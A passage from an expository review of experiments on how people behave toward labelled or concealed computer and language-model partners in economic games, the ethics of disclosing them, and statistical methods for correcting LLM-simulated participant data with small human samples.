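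An experiment with only the two truthful combinations would have shown cooperation falling from 46% to 41%. It would not have shown that the program's actions raised cooperation while its label lowered it by twice as much.

The label made no detectable difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, so a one-round test could have missed the effect. The label also changed what the program did. S++ initially sets its expected payoff to the payoff from mutual cooperation. It lowers that value when its partner defects, which makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The value fell further when people knew they were playing with a program. If a simulated participant responds to others, the effect of labeling it therefore includes its response to being treated differently.

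### One program among three people

The public goods experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, in which each group had three people and one program, also tested the effect of how the program was labeled. The instructions presented the program as a human to 114 of the 236 people in the final sample and as an AI to the other 122. Under each label, the program followed one of three strategies: it contributed all 100 tokens every round, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round.

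Contributions followed almost the same path under both labels, although the researchers had predicted that people would contribute less under the AI label. They started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40. The estimated label effect was −0.40 tokens, with a 90% interval from −3.75 to 2.95, so the result passed an equivalence test (TOST) with a margin of 5 tokens. After the public goods game, people played a single prisoner's dilemma with a supposed member of their group. The label had no significant effect on their choices in that game or on how they rated the social acceptability of different contributions.

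People saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the program had contributed. Their contributions largely overlapped between groups where the program gave everything and groups where it gave nothing. If people hardly reacted to a difference of 100 tokens a round in the program's contribution, it is less surprising that they hardly reacted to its label. The fourth player was also always a program, so the experiment provides no comparison between any of the three strategies and a real person in that role.

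The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, but not the equivalence test or its margin. The result also depends on the statistical model, which controls for what each person and the rest of the group contributed in the previous round. If the label had already lowered those contributions, the estimated label effect would leave out that part of the drop. The 5-token margin is about 0.24 standard deviations of people's average contributions, so the standard deviation is about 21 tokens. A plain comparison of the two sets of people would therefore have a standard error of about 2.7 tokens instead of the model's 2.03, even if members of the same group were independent. It would show equivalence only if the two averages were within about half a token of each other. The groups differed by a few tokens, so a plain comparison would probably have been inconclusive.

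Forty-four people (18.6%) said that they had at some point doubted the description of their group, which was in fact false for those given the "human" label. Excluding all 44 raised the model's label coefficient from 1.1 to 3.1 tokens in favour of the human label. The coefficient was still far from significant, but the estimate was less precise, and the equivalence result applies only to the full sample.

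### Three partners labelled as machines

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, found that labelling partners as machines clearly reduced cooperation in a similar game with 1,988 people. Every group had four people, but in some groups the experimenters told everyone that the other three were computer programs. Because only people played, the drop came from the label and from people's reactions to each other's lower contributions. The researchers call this drop the machine penalty.

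Players received 20 tokens in each of 20 rounds, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6. When people saw only the group's total, the penalty was between 2.4 and 4.0 tokens, or 12% to 20% of their tokens for the round. When they also saw each player's contribution, it was between 1.5 and 5.8 tokens.

In other versions of the game, players could pay to reward or punish each other after each round. The penalty remained when players could only reward or only punish, but there was no clear penalty when they could do both (interval −1.5 to 2.3 tokens). The researchers had not predicted this. They tentatively suggest that people who thought they were playing with machines tested whether they could contribute less and still collect rewards, and that the threat of punishment stopped them.

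Labeling partners as machines or humans can therefore change which mechanism looks best. Among people who believed their partners were machines, allowing both rewards and punishments raised contributions by 1.8 tokens compared with allowing only one of them. Among people who knew their partners were human, it lowered contributions by 1.0 token, a difference that was not statistically significant. A designer who tested these rules with openly simulated partners could conclude that having both is worth the extra complexity, although the experiment found no benefit when people knew their partners were human.

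### GPT-5.2 as a partner

Evidence from two-player games with language models is mixed. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found in a large online experiment that people were less fair, trusting, trustworthy and cooperative, and coordinated less well, when ChatGPT took over their partner's decisions. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), an experiment with 1,152 people, found that language models can overcome the machine penalty in social dilemmas if they can communicate with their partners.

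The most recent experiment, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), also allowed conversation. Between March and June 2026, 234 people in two British laboratories each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which every round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Most played against GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and knew it. The table shows how often they cooperated.

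| Partner | Conversation | People's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% |

When people talked with their partner before every round, they cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person (p = 0.051). The gap shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that there is no machine penalty once people can talk to the machine.

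But this comparison covers only the two truthful combinations, so the label effect could still be negative. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least about nine in ten games, and when cooperation broke down, the person had nearly always defected first. Such a reliable partner could raise cooperation by more than its label lowers it. The two conditions also differed in laboratory and in chat time, which was 120 seconds with GPT-5.2 but 40 seconds between people. The experiment had no condition in which people played each other in silence, so it can't show whether there is a penalty when nobody can talk.

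People may also have responded differently to what their partner did. An estimated 40% of people played tit-for-tat against a person and 0% against GPT-5.2, against which the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation. If so, a program that occasionally defects would provoke less retaliation than a person who does the same. But the estimates are uncertain, because these strategies differ only after someone has defected, and only 16% of rounds with GPT-5.2 in that condition came after a defection.

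### What may reconcile the results

Mutzner and colleagues suggest that labels matter less when people can't see who did what. This may explain part of the difference, since people in two-player games always know whose action they are responding to. But Makovi and colleagues found a penalty even when people saw only totals, and showing individual contributions did not clearly change the penalty.

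The share of players labelled as machines fits the public goods results better. The table gives the effects of the labels as percentages of the most a person could contribute.

| | Others labelled as machines | What people saw | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutzner and colleagues | 1 of 3 | Group total | −3.8% to 3.0% |
| Makovi and colleagues | 1 or 2 of 3 | Group total | No visible difference |
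| Makovi and colleagues | 3 of 3 | Group total | −20% to −12% |
| Makovi and colleagues | 3 of 3 | Each contribution | −29% to −8% |

One possible reason is that people contribute partly to benefit other people. In the experiment by Makovi and colleagues, each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so the other three players received 1.2 tokens in total. Someone who thinks all three are machines may feel that contributing benefits nobody else. If only one of them is a machine, two thirds of the 1.2 tokens still go to people.

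It is unclear whether the penalty grows steadily with the number of machines or appears only when no other people are left. If it grew steadily, one machine would lower contributions by 4% to 7%. That range is just outside the interval that Mutzner and colleagues found, but a plain comparison would be too imprecise to exclude all of it. The experiment by Makovi and colleagues could also have missed a small penalty in the groups with one or two supposed machines, which were an exploratory addition.

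The two experiments also differ in other ways. Makovi and colleagues collected data from Americans in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and described the machines as computer programs. Mutzner and colleagues recruited people from many countries and used the term AI. An experiment that varied both the number of supposed machines and what people see, while keeping the instructions the same, could separate these explanations.

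### Programs that remove social motives

Economists have long used the label effect on purpose. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, asked whether people contribute out of kindness or because they misunderstand the game. They had 20 students play in ordinary groups of four, while another 32 each played with three computers and knew it. The computers' total contribution in each round was three quarters of the average total in the human groups, matching what three people would typically give. Each of these 32 students saw the computers' total before deciding and knew that they could not change it.

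Students contributed 52.8% of their tokens when grouped with people and 28.6% when grouped with computers. Since contributions to computers helped no other player, Houser and Kurzban attributed them to confusion, which would account for about 54% of the contributions in the human groups. Over ten rounds, contributions fell from 46% to 14% with computers, but only from 62% to 51% among people. Houser and Kurzban concluded that contributions fall because people come to understand the game.

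The gap of 24 percentage points can't be attributed to the label alone, because the students playing with computers also knew the others' total in advance and had no chance to encourage them to give more. The study also had only five human groups. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that students might have contributed to save the experimenter money. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) later found that simple learning can't produce the pattern usually attributed to conditional cooperators, and that contributions don't decline purely because of confusion and learning.

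Some behaviour that looks social persists when people know their partners are simulated. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* notes that people also match their contributions to those of computerised partners. It also raises the objection that a game with computers may not be the same as a game with people. This objection also applies when a researcher replaces some players with programs and tells participants, since the remaining people may be contributing for different reasons.

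In the experiments that March reviewed, people generally acted more selfishly and more rationally with computer players, and often learned to exploit them. March excluded studies that deceived participants, so most of these experiments, like Fehr and Tyran's pricing game, mix the effect of knowing that a player is a computer with the effect of how the computer plays.

Two of the studies in the review come closer to isolating the effect of the label. In a 2015 auction experiment by Teubner and colleagues, programs repeated bids people had made in an earlier session. Participants knew only that they were facing computers, and they bid less and showed weaker emotional arousal. In 2018, Farjam and Kirchkamp compared two kinds of asset market in which only people traded, and found smaller price bubbles where participants thought trading programs might be present. A label can therefore make a market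 look more stable than it would be among people who believe everyone else is human.

However, knowing that some participants are simulated doesn't always change how people behave. In Chen and colleagues' matching market, people behaved no differently with programs than with other people, and several auction experiments found little difference in how people behaved against human and computer opponents.

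### Disclosure or deception

Whether the label effect counts as an error depends on the purpose of the test. If programs will openly take part in the finished mechanism, the test groups should receive the same information as the eventual users, because the label effect will be part of the real outcome. If a copy only fills in for someone who dropped out of an experiment on human behaviour, the label effect distorts the result.

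Telling people to ignore the label may not help. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told 190 further participants that people tend to do better if they treat the program like a human. These participants behaved almost exactly like those who knew about the program but weren't given this advice.

Concealing the program removes the label effect, at least among people who don't become suspicious, but it deceives participants. Psychologists and sociologists commonly accept such deception if researchers explain it to participants afterwards. Economists rarely use it, and their field's norms are against it. Makovi and colleagues discuss these norms and argue that their question required deception, because they needed human behaviour that was labelled as a machine's. They also warn that frequent deception leads participants to expect it, so some assume they are playing with machines whatever the instructions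 say. This would weaken the label and make the "all-human" groups a poorer benchmark.

Outside the laboratory, hiding the use of simulated participants may also be unlawful, especially where money or votes are at stake. For example, a hidden program that raises the price in a real auction could count as a fake bidder, so organisers need to check local law. In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argues that people should have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

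Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that asking people for permission at the time doesn't work, because the question reveals that they are dealing with a program. People would have to agree in advance to a general policy that allows some concealment. A laboratory could ask for this when people join its pool of participants, but voters in an election or bidders in a public auction usually haven't agreed to such a policy.

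A researcher can also separate the effects without telling anyone anything false, by comparing four kinds of group:

1. The fourth player is a person, and everyone knows it.
2. The fourth player is a person, and everyone knows that it could be a person or a copy.
3. The fourth player is a copy, and everyone has the same information as in the second kind of group.
4. The fourth player is a copy, and everyone knows it.

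The difference between the first and second kinds is the effect of doubt. The difference between the second and third is the action effect, and the difference between the third and fourth is the effect of removing the doubt. These three effects add up to the total change from an all-human group to one with a disclosed copy. The message is true as long as the researcher actually chooses between a person and a copy at random.

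However, this measures the action effect among people who are unsure whom they are playing with, and that doubt can itself change behaviour, as it did in the asset markets. March describes an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller in which participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who had a 50% chance of meeting a program that played tit-for-tat cooperated more than people in sessions without programs. If the first and second kinds of group differ by more than the equivalence margin, a copy that passes the test among people in doubt has not yet passed it in an ordinary human group.

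## Using a small human sample to correct simulated results

A simulation can still be useful if it fails an equivalence test or if researchers cannot afford to test it. They can estimate the human result from a small human sample and use the simulation to make that estimate more precise.

### Why more simulated data can't remove a bias

Suppose people make a single contribution in a one-round public goods game, and their contributions have a standard deviation of 20 tokens. Simulated participants vary just as much but give 4 tokens too much on average. The average of $n$ people has an expected squared error of $20^2/n$. The average of $m$ simulated participants has an expected squared error of

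$$4^2+\frac{20^2}{m}.$$

Adding simulated participants shrinks only the second term. Even with an unlimited number of them, the error is still 16, the same error that 25 people would give ($400/25=16$).

| Simulated participants | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate number of people | 7 | 20 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 25 |

The limit is the squared standard deviation divided by the squared bias, so halving the bias to 2 tokens would raise the limit to 100 people. The usual error bars don't include this bias. With 10,000 simulated participants, a 95% interval extends only 0.4 tokens either side of an average that is 4 tokens wrong.

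### How many people a model is worth

The researcher doesn't know the bias for a new question, but can estimate its typical size from questions that people have already answered. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use such questions to decide how many simulated answers to count. For each possible number, they build a somewhat widened interval from that many simulated answers and check how often it misses the human average. They choose the largest number for which misses are rare both at that number and at every smaller one. After an adjustment for the widening, this number is how many people the model is worth, as if its answers came from a pool of that many real people, with one picked at random to answer each query.

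Their guarantee holds for any model, but only on average over questions, and the new question must come from the same population as the old ones. It is also weak without many old questions. With about 230, as in their test on opinion surveys, it ensures only about 86% coverage for intervals meant to cover 95%, although in practice their coverage was roughly as intended.

On 385 opinion questions put to Americans, simulated answers from GPT-4o (2024) were about as informative as answers from 58 people, the highest figure among the eight models tested. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the task was to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, the figure was about 20 people or fewer for every model. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, from 2025.

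*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, from December 2026, tests newer models and uses a simpler definition. A model is worth $r$ people if its average squared error over a set of questions equals that of a random sample of $r$ people. In the example above, $r$ is 25. Each of 16 models received a description of the population and estimated the percentage of people who would choose each answer. On 961 older survey questions, the models were worth between 6 and 23 people. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked highest, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 21. On 250 poll questions asked after the models' training had ended, the range was higher, at 7 to 49, mainly because more of these polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models did better.

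These figures are lower than GPT-4o's 58 partly because the older surveys cover many countries. The definitions also differ, since Huang and colleagues' number depends on a model's larger misses and the newer one depends on the model's average squared error. In the December paper, a version of the earlier formula typically gave a little over half of $r$ on the paper's own data.

With this definition, combining the two sources is easy. If $n$ people average $\bar x$ and the simulation predicts $c$, the best weighted average counts the simulation as $r$ extra people:

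$$\frac{n\bar x+rc}{n+r}.$$

The combined estimate is as accurate, on average, as one from $n+r$ people. If 100 people ($n$) contribute 50 tokens on average and a simulation worth 25 people ($r$) predicts 56, the combined estimate is 51.2. When the researchers tried this with all the models combined, using weights from other surveys, the estimate with 20 people was as accurate as one from 43 people alone, and the estimate with 100 was as accurate as one from 123.

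That average can hide large errors on individual questions. Half of the best model's total squared error came from the tenth of questions it predicted worst. If the simulation in the example were 12 tokens off, combining it with the 100 people would raise the expected squared error from 4.0 to 8.3.

Using more models barely helps because they share the errors described earlier. On the older surveys, all 16 models together were worth only 25 people, compared with 23 for the best one alone. Real answers to related questions help much more. On weekly US polls, adding 12 other models to Claude Fable 5.2 raised its worth from 31 people to 33, while putting the real results of half the survey in its prompt raised it to about 50. For subgroups such as young voters, telling the model how the whole population had answered raised its worth from 27 members of the subgroup to 163. A designer could similarly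 give a model the human results from related mechanisms, but these gains were measured on opinion polls and may not carry over to games.

### Correcting a simulation with paired responses

The weighted average relies on the new question resembling old ones. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need that resemblance because it measures the simulation's error on the new question. Broska, Howes and van Loon apply it to experiments that combine people with language models in *The Mixed Subjects Design* (2025). They treat human responses as the gold standard and simulated responses as observations that may or may not be informative.

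Suppose 100 people fill in a short questionnaire and then make a contribution. For each of them, the model sees the questionnaire and predicts the contribution. The model also predicts contributions for a much larger number of people, real or hypothetical, from the same population. Let $\bar Y$ be the 100 people's average contribution, $\bar f_n$ the average prediction for those same people, and $\bar f_N$ the average prediction for the $N$ others. The corrected estimate is

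$$\hat\theta=\bar Y-\lambda\,(\bar f_n-\bar f_N).$$

If the model predicts higher giving for the 100 participants than for the others, the sample probably contains unusually generous people, so the formula lowers their average. For example, if the participants give an average of 52 tokens, the model predicts an average of 60 for them and 57 for the others, and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the estimate is $52-0.6\times3=50.2$. The predictions for the participants are 8 tokens too high on average, but a constant bias shifts both predicted averages equally and cancels out.

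The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the model counts. With unlimited simulated data, $\bar f_N$ has no sampling error, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2-2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2\right),$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the human contributions and the predictions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The variance is lowest at $\lambda=\rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, where it equals $\sigma_Y^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. The sample is then as informative as

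$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

people. With a correlation of 0.6, 100 people do the work of about 156. If there are only as many extra predictions as people, the figure is 122, and with ten times as many it is 149.

| Correlation | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What 100 people are worth | 104 | 114 | 156 | 278 | 526 |

The correction therefore needs a simulation that predicts how people differ from one another, while the weighted average needs only an accurate prediction of the population's average. A model that predicts that average perfectly but can't distinguish between people is useless for the correction. A model that predicts 30 tokens too many for everyone, but correctly predicts who gives more than whom, is ideal for the correction and useless for the weighted average. The digital twins' correlation of about 0.2, for example, would make a sample of 100 people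 only as precise as one of 104.

### What the correction assumes and guarantees

With a large enough human sample, the corrected estimate centres on the true human average and its error bars are valid, however bad the model is. With a well-chosen $\lambda$, it is also at least as precise as the human sample alone. Hullman and colleagues set out the conditions:

- The people in the sample and the people behind the extra predictions come from the same population, or the researcher can reweight them so that they match.
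- Nobody trained the model on the human responses used for the correction. Choosing a prompt because it fits those responses causes the same problem.
- The observations are independent of each other.

The guarantee also applies across many samples. No method can ensure that any one estimate is free of error, and a very small human sample gives a poor estimate of the best $\lambda$.

In practice, the gains have been modest. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.35. Hullman and colleagues also cite a study of two large surveys in which the gain was at most 14%. They expect better models to help, but only up to the limit set by people's inconsistency.

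Whether gains of this size are worthwhile depends on prices. Suppose a person costs £2.50, as in the public goods experiment, and a simulated response costs 6p, roughly what Shah and colleagues paid per bidder. With a correlation of 0.6, the cheapest way to match the precision of 100 people is to recruit 71 and buy about 350 simulated responses, including those paired with the 71. This costs about £199 instead of £250. With a correlation below about 0.3, no mix is cheaper than people alone. If a simulated response costs 1p, that threshold falls to about 0.13. Broska and colleagues provide a power analysis that researchers can use to choose the mix before collecting data.

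### Why tuning doesn't make a simulation interchangeable with people

Many researchers skip the correction and instead adjust the model or prompt until the model reproduces some known human results, then treat its answers to related questions as if people had given them. Hullman and colleagues argue that this approach can't support a confirmatory study, which tests a definite hypothesis about people.

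One reason is memorisation, as with the famous games discussed earlier. The other reason applies even to a model that is accurate on average. Suppose simulated players give 2 tokens too much under one mechanism and 2 too little under another. Their average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the mechanisms is off by 4 tokens. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression result by about 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

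Tuning can reduce such errors, but it can't establish that the remaining ones are unrelated to what the researcher is studying. That would require human results for the new question, which would make the simulation unnecessary. Jessica Hullman's blog post on the same argument, *Validating language models as study participants*, compares substituting simulated results for human ones without adjustment to reporting a causal effect without checking the conditions that causal estimates require.

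Hullman and colleagues themselves raise a similar objection to the correction. A researcher with enough human data to estimate the model's error reliably may have enough to answer the question without the model. They think the extra work makes most sense where precision matters a lot and the budget is limited, as in research on health interventions.

### Simulation for exploration

Supporters of simulation can reply that much research isn't confirmatory. Stanford University (2025) lists lower-stakes uses, such as testing assumptions, running pilots and estimating the sample size a study needs. An error here does less harm because the final result still comes from human participants. Hullman and colleagues accept simulating many designs and running only the promising ones with people, but they doubt that this will be as efficient as it sounds.

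The main concern with simulated results is false positives. In a comparison with 156 published studies, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose 10 out of 100 possible rule changes really affect people. At those rates, a simulation would flag about 8 of the 10 real effects and 75 of the 90 false ones. Only about one in ten flagged changes would be real, no better than choosing at random. Ranking changes by the size of the simulated effect may work better than selecting the significant ones, although small differences in rank probably mean little. In another set of tests, simulations got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both failures were among the smaller effects.

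Simulated pilots can also make a study too small. If simulated groups vary half as much as human groups, a researcher who uses the simulated groups' standard deviation to plan the equivalence test described earlier would recruit 69 groups in each arm instead of the 275 needed.

Some exploratory uses don't require the simulation to resemble people. Hullman suggests using language models to generate unusual but plausible data, then checking whether the planned analysis can handle it. For a public goods game, the data could be sessions in which one player never contributes or everyone stops contributing in the same round.

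### Correcting the results of games

In a game where players react to one another, the group is the unit of observation, so the correction has to pair a whole human group with a whole simulated one. The $n$ in the formulas is then the number of groups, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of paired groups.

Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that the standard method can fail when observations are related. In data on television news, its 95% intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time. Their version can restore 95% coverage, and it allows any kind of dependence within a cluster as long as the clusters are independent. It also handles clusters in which only some items have human labels, but this doesn't extend to games that mix people and copies. In a group of two people and two copies, the people react to the copies,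 so their data can't be treated as half the data from an all-human group.

Each simulated group also has to be based on information about the members of the human group it is paired with, such as their questionnaire answers or how they played an earlier game. If every simulated group starts from the same generic prompt, the simulated groups differ only by chance. Their outcomes are then unrelated to those of the human groups, the best $\lambda$ is zero, and the researcher is left with the human average.

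Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried the correction on both individuals and groups in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They simulated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o, using one program for each original participant. In the original experiments, people decided alone, in 406 groups of equals, or in 365 groups where advisers spoke to a leader who then decided. In five of the six group comparisons, the treatment moved simulated and human decisions in the same direction.

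For individuals, adding the simulation to a quarter of the human data barely improved the estimate, even with the best weight on the simulation (only about 0.11 to 0.12). The average error was 0.086 with that human data alone, 0.085 with the best weight and 0.100 with the full correction ($\lambda=1$). The full correction halved the simulation's typical error, from 0.224 to 0.112, but was still less accurate than the human data alone.

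Zhu, Hu and colleagues also tested whether simulation could correct an unrepresentative human sample, for example one with too many conservatives or too many men. Across 120,000 random draws, the adjustment moved the estimate in the right direction 54% of the time but brought it closer to the full human result only 41% of the time, because it often overshot. It increased the average error at every sample size and in every task, possibly because different kinds of people responded similarly to the treatments, so the unrepresentative samples needed little correction.

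For groups, they paired human and simulated results by group and treatment, and the correction again moved the simulated estimates towards the human ones. They did not report whether the corrected estimates were better than estimates from the human groups alone. A large gain seems unlikely, because they drew the simulated members' personalities separately from the group's real membership, so a simulated group carried little information about its human counterpart. They recommend using the simulations to choose which treatments to test with people.

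A correction also applies only to the mechanism in which the researcher measured it. In the markets with experts and customers, GPT-5.1's error was small without the verifiability rule and much larger with it. A correction based on the small error would have slightly increased the larger one.

The correction needed also depends on the share of players who are simulated. In the earlier example of falling contributions, a correction measured in a group with one copy would remove less than a third of the error in a group of four copies.

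A researcher interested in many mechanisms can treat each mechanism as one observation. For the 60 auction designs from the first section, the researcher could simulate all 60 and run human auctions under, say, 20 of them chosen at random. The correction then estimates average human revenue across the 60 designs. Human and simulated results could be much more strongly correlated across designs than across individuals, because a reserve price or a closing rule may move human and simulated revenue in the same direction. Random choice also deals with memorisation, since the tested designs are as likely as the others to be in the model's training data. But 20 designs is a small sample for a method whose guarantees depend on large ones, and the corrected average doesn't show how wrong the simulation is about any one of the 40 designs that people never played.
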